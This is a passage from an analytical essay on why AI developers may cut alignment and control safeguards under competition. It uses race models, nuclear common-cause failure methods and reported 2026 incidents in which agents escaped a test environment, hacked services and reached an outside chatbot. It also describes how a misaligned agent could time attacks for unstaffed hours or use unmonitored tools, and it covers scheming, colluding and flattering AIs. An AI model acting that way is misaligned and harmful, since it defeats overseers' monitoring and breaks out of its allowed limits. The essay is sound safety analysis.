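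Close races are dangerous in this model too. When θ is high, a subsidy that helps a trailing company catch up gives both companies a reason to cut corners, whereas a company with a very large advantage can be safe and still win. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues assume that companies all choose once, at the same time. They also assume that a company that loses the race gets nothing, however friendly its rivals are.

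### Can rivals hold back without being forced?

Real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full race, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

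Whether firms race depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, a permanent race cannot be an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down, even against a rival that never slows down. In between, racing and restraint are both stable. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep the race going.

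Restraint is harder when progress is hidden. A firm that can develop a stronger model internally for several months before anyone finds out can build a lead that its rival's late response won't erase. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the firms could shorten this delay. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that information increases the danger. The findings differ mostly because of how often the developers make decisions. A team that chooses only once can use information about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that keep adjusting can also use it to check that the other side is still holding back.

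People playing a simplified race in an experiment behaved similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and their own position, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that a developer could quickly become less willing to spend resources on control when it loses its lead, although the players were not running AI companies.

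In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which uses illustrative numbers, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interests, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. If every lab instead had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, up from 5 percent, but could still choose its own speed, the chance would fall only to 53.6 percent.

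When one lab in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Most of the haste in the model comes from the contest for commercial leadership, but Gan set the strength of that contest so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs race for this reason. It is better evidence that safety spending and speed are separate choices, and that a developer can bear the full control tax and still go too fast.

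### How much of a lead does a pause cost?

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model with freely downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If everything else at the company stopped too, a two-week pause would use up about 15 percent of that lead, or all of the lead over a closed rival two weeks behind.

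Pausing one activity usually delays a developer by less than the length of the pause. During OpenAI's August pause, the company kept running smaller-scale training and evaluations, and some of the paused work may not have been holding up the next release. Computing power also keeps growing while a developer waits. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research moves the end point only from 18 months to about 22.

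Continuous monitoring can shrink a developer's lead more than a short pause would. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If monitoring added 20 percent to the cost of all of a developer's research compute, and the developer could not buy more, a year's research would take about five weeks longer. If monitoring covered only a quarter of that compute, the delay would be about nine days. On these assumptions, a developer could protect more of its lead by quietly monitoring less of its compute than by refusing a short pause.

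### Cuts that outsiders cannot see

Customers and rivals notice when a developer cancels a release or rewrites a public policy, but they can't easily tell whether its monitor reads all of its agents' activity or only half. Suppose a cut would save the developer $100 million but cost it $500 million in lost trust if discovered. If discovery is certain, the developer loses $400 million. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected cost of discovery is $50 million, so the developer gains $50 million on average.

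Coverage is an obvious place for such a cut, because a developer can monitor less of its activity and still report the same overhead on the part it monitors. It can also review a smaller random sample of the activity that a cheap screen has cleared. In the earlier worked example, cutting that sample from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the monitoring overhead from 11 percent to about 9. The developer would also find only about a fifth as many of the screen's mistakes, so its record might appear to improve. Leaving night alerts until morning saves several salaries, and nobody outside notices unless something goes wrong at night.

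Competition also puts pressure on some visible safeguards, because customers dislike false alarms and delays. Limited monitoring does not prove that competition caused a cut. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and a careful developer short of computing power might have done the same.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and OpenAI's rival clause

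In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

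An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. It had put safeguards in place for its existing models at reasonable cost, but expected that this might not be possible at higher levels.

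In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as updated in July, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its frontier competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the race models predict the deepest cuts.

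thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The change did not, however, remove any monitor or sandbox. Anthropic also took on new duties, including public risk reports every three to six months and outside review of some of them. What it gave up was an advance promise to accept a potentially very large cost, and such promises matter most when competition makes them expensive to keep.

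A year earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

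OpenAI's policy requires it to announce any adjustment, so an unannounced cut would breach the policy. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to that risk. Two developers could each reason this way about the other, and both could end up with weaker safeguards than either would have chosen alone.

### OpenAI's pauses and the release it shelved

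OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 suggests the opposite. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold afterward. One trigger was the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was a set of test results. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the July incident.

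Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people would be unable to proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met, however long that took.

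OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after the agent in training reached an outside chatbot. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing safety chief Saachi Jain, reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements slow its releases.

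OpenAI decided not to pass the 20 percent monitoring overhead on to customers. This is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the pauses, because competition might have made it hard to charge customers for internal research anyway.

These decisions are hard to square with the claim that developers never slow down unless someone forces them. The August pause even came while OpenAI's closest rival kept going. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, citing a 186-page risk report, had argued days earlier that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue without a pause. (Anthropic may have been right about that, so its decision is not evidence that it was cutting control.)

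But both pauses followed a security incident, and under the private rule even a purely self-interested developer would put more into safeguards after one. An incident raises the developer's estimate of p₀. It also raises s, because customers and governments are now watching and will be less forgiving next time. A developer that responds this way does take safety into account, but it may add safeguards only after an accident they could have prevented.

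The shelved release is better evidence that a developer will hold back before harm occurs, since the reported reason was a failed test. But OpenAI had tightened its standards after the July incident, and it might have released the same model a year earlier. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which thezvi noted in *AI #195*. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival caught up.

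### The effect of going public

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that they are seeking multi-trillion-dollar valuations and face pressure to keep releasing better models to justify them. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, which frontier developers will have to earn back by outpacing competitors. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom told Axios that market pressure will partly determine how long OpenAI's safety effort lasts.

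A stock market listing could also strengthen the case for control, because a highly valued company has more to lose from an accident. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a serious accident would cut its value by 5 percent, or $50 billion. Lowering the chance of that accident by one percentage point would then be worth $500 million to shareholders, more than the $200 million cost of the monitor that the developer in the opening example did not buy.

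But the same valuation makes delay more expensive. If investors took a two-week delay as a sign that the company was losing its lead, and its value fell by just 0.1 percent, shareholders would lose $1 billion, twice what the monitor was worth to them. They would see that loss the same day, whereas an accident that the monitor prevented would never show up in the share price. The effect on the company's decisions depends on whether its managers answer to those shareholders and whether they expect to still be there when an accident happens.

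## How much protection do two safeguards give when they share a cause?

In the earlier example of a thousand companies, control cut the danger tenfold if it failed independently of alignment, and not at all if the two always failed together. Real safeguards are usually somewhere in between. Reliability engineers have worked since the 1970s on estimating how likely safeguards are to fail together, especially in nuclear power plants.

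They start from conditional probability. If A is the event that alignment fails and C the event that control fails, then:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C given A)

If alignment and control fail independently, P(C given A) equals P(C), so a developer can multiply the two failure rates to get the chance that both fail. A shared cause makes P(C given A) larger than P(C), because a developer whose alignment has failed is more likely to be affected by the shared cause.

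Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a mistake in a calibration procedure. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several items to that fault, such as having the same staff calibrate every sensor. At an AI developer, the root cause might be a decision to cut safety spending, and the coupling factor would be having the same managers set the budgets for both alignment and control.

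### The beta factor

The most widely used model of such failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables the other safeguard too. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the shared cause accounts for βp and separate causes account for (1 − β)p. Both safeguards fail if the shared cause strikes or if two separate failures happen to coincide:

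P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing (p = 0.1) and a shared cause accounts for a tenth of those failures (β = 0.1), the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, or about 1.8 percent. That is nearly double the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent.

| β | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
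|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 1% |

Shared causes matter more when the safeguards are more reliable. At β = 0.1, a shared cause raises the chance that both safeguards fail by about 80 percent if each fails one time in ten, but makes it about 11 times as high if each fails one time in a hundred. Shared causes also limit how much a third safeguard can help. If all three fail one time in ten and the shared cause disables them all, the chance that they fail together is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if they were independent. Adding more safeguards of the same kind could never bring the figure below 1 percent.

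Engineers rarely have enough data to measure β, so they often estimate it with a checklist. Humphreys proposed one in 1987 that gives a β of 0.30 if every factor is at its worst and 0.001 if every factor is at its best. It gives operating procedures the most weight, more than the physical separation of the equipment. The international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions, two of which concern competence, training and safety culture. It gives sensors a β between 0.01 and 0.10. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the standard's scores seem arbitrary and that nobody has explained them.

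Those ranges come from hardware, and nobody has estimated a β for alignment and control. The formula also assumes two similar safeguards. When they differ, engineers sometimes use the geometric mean of the two failure rates, which works only if the rates are similar. Suppose alignment fails 50 percent of the time and control 0.5 percent. The geometric mean is 5 percent, and with β = 0.1 the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.7 percent, which is impossible because control fails only 0.5 percent of the time.

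### Management as a shared cause

Putting two pumps in separate rooms can keep one fire from destroying both, but it doesn't protect them from a manager who neglects maintenance in both rooms. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, a 2005 review by Ghosh and Apostolakis, cites a case in which one organizational weakness, poor "goal prioritization," led to failures in a start-up boiler and a steam valve. Risk models typically include common causes only for similar equipment, so they would miss this link. Alignment and control also differ from each other, so a similar model could miss an organizational weakness that affects both.

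Several methods try to include management in the calculation. One is SAM (System-Action-Management), which Paté-Cornell and Murphy developed through studies of an oil-platform disaster, the space shuttle's heat shield and the risks of anesthesia. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) argues that classical risk analysis concentrates on the physical system and leaves out the reasons people make errors.

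The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates SAM with a ship that loses propulsion, drifts aground and spills oil. The analyst first estimates the probability of each step given the steps before it. The analyst then adds human errors, because bad maintenance makes a loss of propulsion more likely and an unskilled crew is worse at controlling the drift. Finally, the analyst adds management, because time and budget limits affect maintenance and personnel policy affects the crew's skill. A company that cuts spending on both maintenance and crew raises two probabilities in the same chain, and an analyst who treated them as unrelated would underestimate the chance of a spill.

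*The work process analysis model (WPAM)* (Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis, 1994) starts from minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause an accident. A misaligned agent together with failed control would be one. An analyst labels each failure by the work process, team, equipment and kind of fault involved, and scores how closely each pair of failures is linked. For kind of fault, for example, two similar human errors score 1.0, two dissimilar human errors 0.5 and two dissimilar hardware faults 0.01. The analyst combines these scores with expert judgments of how much each organizational factor matters to recalculate how likely the second failure is once the first has happened.

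Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a preliminary case study in which this doubled the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. Another method, the omega factor, separates the failures inherent in a component from those the organization causes. Its developers examined ten years of reports on one kind of safety pump at several plants and attributed 75 percent of the events to organizational factors such as weak procedures or training.

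Nuclear engineers are confident that management affects several safeguards at once, but after decades of operating experience they still have no agreed, reliable way to estimate by how much. Ghosh and Apostolakis found no consensus on a method in 2005 and doubted whether anyone could yet make such an estimate successfully. *Organizational Factors in PRA* (Peters, Morrow and colleagues, 2019) still listed organizational factors as a long-recognized gap in risk models. *A Discourse on the Incorporation of Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Pence and Mohaghegh, 2020) identified four open questions in a debate that began in the 1980s. AI developers have far less experience to draw on than the nuclear industry does.

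### A model with two types of developer

Ghosh and Apostolakis mention a Swedish report's hypothesis that the same equipment fails more often at a plant with a poor safety culture than at a normal one, and less often at a plant with a good one. The model below applies this idea to AI developers, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose 80 percent of developers are careful and 20 percent are neglectful. At a careful developer, alignment and control each fail 5 percent of the time. At a neglectful one, each fails 50 percent of the time. Within each type the failures are independent, so nothing links the two safeguards except the kind of company that runs them. Among a thousand developers, the expected numbers are:

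| Type | Developers | Alignment fails | Control fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Neglectful | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 140 | 52 |

Each safeguard fails 14 percent of the time overall. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail at about 2.0 percent of developers (0.14 × 0.14). Both actually fail at 5.2 percent of developers, and neglectful developers account for 96 percent of these joint failures.

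The beta-factor formula gives the same result when β is about 0.30. That is the worst score on Humphreys's checklist and three times the highest value IEC 61508 gives for sensors. A fairly ordinary difference between companies can therefore make the failures of two safeguards more strongly correlated than engineers usually assume for a pair of sensors.

The excess over independence has an exact formula, which also works when alignment and control have different failure rates:

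P(both fail) = (average alignment failure rate × average control failure rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much developers that are worse than average at alignment also tend to be worse than average at control. Here, careful developers are 9 percentage points better than average on both safeguards and neglectful ones are 36 points worse, so the covariance is (0.8 × 0.09²) + (0.2 × 0.36²) = 0.0324. Adding the 0.0196 expected under independence gives 0.052.

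The covariance depends on whether the same companies neglect both safeguards. If 20 percent of developers neglect alignment, 20 percent neglect control, and the two kinds of neglect are unrelated, each safeguard still fails 14 percent of the time, but joint failure falls to 2.0 percent. If no developer neglects both, perhaps because companies with weak alignment compensate with strong control, joint failure falls further, to about 1.2 percent. Published failure rates for each safeguard would be identical in all these cases, so they can be distinguished only with evidence about how individual developers behave.

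Even in the pessimistic version, control is well worth having. It reduces the number of developers where harm could follow from 140, all those whose alignment has failed, to 52. This cuts the risk from 14 percent to 5.2 percent, a reduction of 63 percent, compared with 86 percent if the two safeguards failed independently. Although control is much less reliable at the neglectful developers than at the careful ones, it prevents more harm there (50 cases against 38) because they have most of the misaligned agents.

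Making careful developers safer only slightly reduces total joint failures. If careful developers halve both of their failure rates, their joint failures drop from 2 to 0.5 per thousand developers, but the 50 at neglectful developers remain.

| Change | Both fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | |
| Careful developers halve both failure rates | 5.05% | 3% |
| Half of the neglectful developers become careful | 2.7% | 48% |
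| Neglectful developers halve their control failures only | 2.7% | 48% |
| Neglectful developers halve both failure rates | 1.45% | 72% |

A new monitoring technique that only careful developers adopt would therefore hardly affect the total, but a cruder one that neglectful developers could not avoid using would affect it a lot. This depends on counting every developer equally. If careful developers ran most of the powerful agents, or the ones that could do the most damage, their remaining failures should count for more.

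In the model, learning that one safeguard has failed also raises the probability that the other has. A randomly chosen developer has a 20 percent chance of being neglectful and a 14 percent chance of having failed control. If its alignment is known to have failed, those chances rise to 71 percent (100/140) and 37 percent (52/140). The US nuclear regulator takes account of this kind of link when it judges how serious an equipment failure was, and *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning behind its approach. An AI developer that finds a badly misaligned agent likewise has reason to inspect its monitoring, even if the monitor caught the problem.

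### When is neglect a single point of failure?

In the model above, neglect makes joint failure a hundred times more likely, but not inevitable. Alignment and control both fail at 25 percent of neglectful developers, compared with 0.25 percent of careful ones. The other 75 percent of neglectful developers still have at least one working safeguard, so neglect is not a single point of failure, meaning one fault that is enough to bring down a whole system.

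This changes as neglect becomes more severe. If each safeguard at a neglectful developer fails with probability q, both fail with probability q²:

| Each safeguard fails (q) | Both fail (q²) | Risk that control removes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 30% |
| 90% | 81% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% |

Neglect amounts to a single point of failure only near the bottom of the table, where control removes almost none of the risk and a company that appears to have two safeguards in effect has none. For this to happen, neglect has to make both failures nearly certain, for example because the company trains its agent with no serious safety testing and runs it with no monitor. A developer with a mediocre monitor and half-finished evaluations is in much more danger than a careful one, but control still removes some of its risk.

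Safeguards that need little upkeep could keep working longer when neglected. A firewall that blocks an agent's internet access might work for months after managers lose interest, but a monitor stops protecting anyone the day people stop reading its alerts. So q could be much higher for some parts of control than for others, even at the same company.

### Overlap among alignment techniques

Safeguards can also share weaknesses that have nothing to do with management. Dung and Mai looked for such weaknesses among seven alignment techniques. For each one they asked whether any of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance that it fails. One condition is that developers are unwilling to pay for safety. The others are:

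- AI abilities grow to extreme levels or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behavior learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
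|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by a written set of principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
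| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, the three cheapest techniques to adopt, share almost all their failure conditions. Every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two, so combining all three adds much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Dangerous generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, if the two prove compatible, because dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

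These counts don't translate into a value for β. Dung and Mai relied on their own reading of the literature and call their analysis exploratory. They did not estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. Some entries are also debatable. Their written discussion treats rapid capability growth as a threat to Scientist AI and suggests that deception and collusion may threaten iterated amplification, but their summary table is more favorable on all three points.

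Technical overlap and a shared organization need different fixes. Two techniques that fail under the same conditions will do so at every company that uses them, however careful, but a developer can replace one with something technically different. If the shared cause is neglect, technical variety helps much less, because managers can underfund two different safeguards as easily as two similar ones. In the two-type model, technical overlap would link the failures within each type and raise the probability of joint failure above 5.2 percent.

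The two problems can also make each other worse. In Dung and Mai's analysis, the techniques that avoid most of the common weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are also the expensive ones. A developer that pays only for cheap alignment would end up with the techniques that share the most weaknesses. Neglect would then make each safeguard weaker and the safeguards more likely to fail together.

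### Does the arithmetic work against an intelligent adversary?

All of these calculations treat failures as chance events, like pump breakdowns. An obvious objection is that a misaligned agent could study the safeguards and act when they are weakest, such as during the night shift. A sufficiently capable agent might also get through any number of weak layers about as easily as through one.

The objection is right about rates that average over many cases. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of the misbehavior in a test. If it misses the other 5 percent at random, an agent that misbehaves once has a 5 percent chance of going undetected. But if the misses all come from one tool that the monitor doesn't cover, an agent that knows this can use that tool and go undetected every time. Similarly, if people answer alerts for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, there is a 24 percent chance that someone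 is on duty when an incident happens at a random time, but no chance if an agent waits until Friday evening, when nobody is working.

One defense is to audit actions at random. If an auditor examines a random 10 percent of an agent's actions, and the agent can't predict or influence the sample, the auditor has a 10 percent chance of examining any harmful action, no matter when the agent takes it.

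The arithmetic still holds if "control fails" means that the agent could find and use some way past the safeguards at any time during its deployment. A control evaluation, in which a skilled team searches for such a way, comes closer to measuring this than an average detection rate does. Failure rates defined this way will be higher. Suppose an agent that chooses when to act raises control's failure rate from 5 to 20 percent at careful developers and from 50 to 90 percent at neglectful ones. Joint failure then rises from 5.2 to 9.8 percent, and neglectful developers still account for 92 percent of it. If the agent could defeat control everywhere, joint failure would reach 14 percent, and neglectful developers' share would fall to 71 percent, due entirely to their worse alignment. Neglecting control therefore matters most for agents that only good control can stop, and alignment is the only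 protection against agents that can defeat any control.

Many incidents do not involve an adversary. For example, an overeager agent that deletes the wrong files is not looking for a gap in the monitoring, so ordinary failure rates describe that case reasonably well.

Statistics from real incidents can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the misaligned agents at 140 developers in the original model can all tell whether control would stop them, and act only if it would not. Control would deter the agents at 88 developers, and those at the other 52 would attack and succeed. Observers would see only the 52 successful attacks and might conclude that control never works. The deterred agents would still be misaligned and undetected, so they could act later if their developers let control weaken.

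## Would a developer that neglects alignment also neglect control?

The two-type model assumed that the same companies neglect both safeguards. Joint failure would be much rarer if the two kinds of neglect were unrelated, or if companies made up for weak alignment with strong control. Safety researchers have given reasons to expect each of these patterns, mostly in essays on the forum LessWrong and in the replies to them.

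### One set of managers, two weak safeguards

Alignment and control both guard against the danger of misaligned AI. An executive who thinks misalignment is science fiction has no reason to pay for training that prevents it or a monitor that looks for it. Even one who believes in the danger can neglect both by rushing a launch.

Alignment and control also depend on the same staff. The people most willing to build a monitor for misaligned agents are often those who would otherwise work on alignment, so a company that stopped hiring them would lose the people who build both safeguards. One reply in a discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, a 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris, warned that a company might stop hiring employees who worry about misalignment because it decides they cause constant trouble.

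In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth describes several ways an organization can fail at alignment. Leaders may never ask the alignment team to work on the hard problem. They may want the team only to make the project look safe, which Wentworth calls safetywashing. Or they may ask for a solution in good faith, but their large, clumsy organization then carries out a simplified version that doesn't work. All three could happen just as easily to a monitoring team.

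Shlegeris comes closest to claiming that alignment and control always decline together, though none of these writers goes that far. He defines a "rushed unreasonable developer" as one that is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. If most careless companies fit that definition, companies should rank in much the same order on alignment as on control, and a company that gets worse at one should soon get worse at the other.

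### Control on a small budget

Shlegeris nevertheless thinks such a company could end up with some control. He imagines ten employees who take misalignment seriously at a company that claims to do so but does little about it. They have little influence, but the company lets its staff start their own projects. Whatever they build has to use few resources and make almost no extra work for anyone else, or their colleagues will have it removed. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the company's risk substantially.

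Control suits these conditions better than alignment because one team can handle most of the complexity. Ten people can run a monitor over the company's logs without asking anyone else to change how they work, but changing how the company trains its main model requires involving the people who train it. The team can also start late, since it can add a monitor to a model that has already finished training. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argued earlier that controlling the first very useful AIs needs no fundamental breakthroughs, so outsiders could develop much of the work and hand it over. And because logs and access limits also protect trade secrets, an executive who dismisses misalignment might pay for them anyway.

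Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unchanged. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated large companies' systems are. He made one exception, for asynchronous monitoring of internal AI use, particularly if the company found some of the analysis useful for other purposes.

They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3 percent of the company's compute. Shah reasoned that ten people among a thousand researchers might start with 1 percent and end up with perhaps 0.3 percent, because the company would value their work less than other research. If internal agents use a quarter of the company's compute, and monitoring adds 20 percent to whatever it covers, then monitoring all of the agents would take 5 percent of the company's compute. The team could cover 60 percent of the agents'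 activity with 3 percent, 20 percent with 1 percent, and 6 percent with 0.3 percent. It could cover a good deal more by starting with a screen that uses little compute, and Shah thought that a team could do useful safety work even with 0.3 percent.

The argument is convincing for only part of control. Reviewing logs after the fact hardly inconveniences colleagues, but blocking actions, requiring human approval and withholding tools all slow people down, and a careless company would probably refuse these measures or drop them at the first deadline. If Shlegeris is right, careless companies should be better at control than at alignment, with gaps in the measures that get in people's way. Rankings of companies by control and by alignment should then match only loosely.

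The argument also depends on having the ten people. Shlegeris advises most safety staff not to leave companies that employ very few of them, and so concedes that even control measures that take few resources need people to implement them.

### When one safeguard excuses the lack of the other

Some researchers fear that control could make alignment worse. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit assumes that society would stop most early AI attempts to seize power, even without control. A failed attempt in public would frighten people and push companies to take alignment more seriously. If control stops the same attempt inside the company, Kulveit expects the public to hear only a vague statement that the safety systems worked. The company has a strong incentive to play the event down and carry on.

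He compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so a flood that bursts the dam does more damage than it would have done before the dam was built. For an AI developer, the houses are poorly aligned agents. Suppose control stops nine in ten of the harmful acts that a misaligned agent attempts. If a company would run one such agent without control, but feels safe enough to run twenty with it, the harm doubles.

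A defender of control answered that looking for misbehavior should produce more evidence of danger than not looking. Many of the worst failures would never reach the public. If a model sabotages its developer's research or starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the developer's computers, nobody will catch it unless the company does. Kulveit replied by asking whether any company would really shut down after catching its model doing this. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after its monitor caught an agent reaching an outside chatbot, falls between the two positions, since it was far more than a vague statement but not a shutdown.

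Control is also meant for running models that nobody trusts. In his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as a control problem. A developer that keeps using such a model behind strong safeguards may therefore be using control as intended. Control becomes an excuse only if the developer stops trying to fix the model, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay called control a stopgap that could either buy time to solve the real problem or hide it until too late, and did not predict which.

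Conversely, confidence in alignment can lead a company to relax its control. One contributor to the discussion *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?* uses the term "alignment uncanny valley" for the dangerous stage when a model is reliable enough that people are tempted to trust it with sensitive work, but its developer can't push the chance of failure arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a company would give no sensitive tasks to an agent that goes wrong one time in a hundred, but it might give a million to an agent that goes wrong one time in 100,000. The more reliable agent would then do more harm, because about ten of the tasks it was trusted with would go wrong.

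The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's technical and safety document for the model, calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm from misalignment in a large external release, and adds, "There is no substitute for this." A less careful company could abuse this position. OpenAI values monitoring mainly for showing how its models misbehave, and also as an additional layer of protection.

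The ranking is reasonable, since no monitor catches everything. But the same document reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. Monitors that can also see the model's actions still work reliably, but OpenAI says that if the trend continues, it could soon lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI would then have to rely more on alignment just as alignment became harder to check, because some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI has not used the argument to cut monitoring. It says it remains committed to keeping its models monitorable, and it accepts the 20 percent overhead.

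If trade-offs like these are common, companies with strong control should tend to have weaker alignment than others that spend about as much on safety. A comparison of all companies could hide this pattern, because some have far more safety staff than others. Suppose one company has 100 safety staff and another has 10, each split evenly between alignment and monitoring. If the first company moves 30 people from alignment to monitoring, it has 20 on alignment and 80 on monitoring. Monitoring has crowded out alignment there, but the company still has more people on both than the second company does.

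### Neglect and ignorance

A company can also fail at alignment without neglecting it, because nobody yet knows how to align very capable systems reliably. In the main scenario of Wentworth's essay, a company builds an AI good enough to do alignment research and asks it how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The alignment team can't test this work properly without building the superintelligence, so the company believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead.

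He gives several variants. The AI may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favorite ideas. The researchers may ask it to attack its own proposal and receive a convincing defense with a hidden flaw. Or someone may correctly establish that the AI is not scheming, and the team may take this as proof that the research is sound. None of these failures involves a budget cut, and spending more might only produce more slop.

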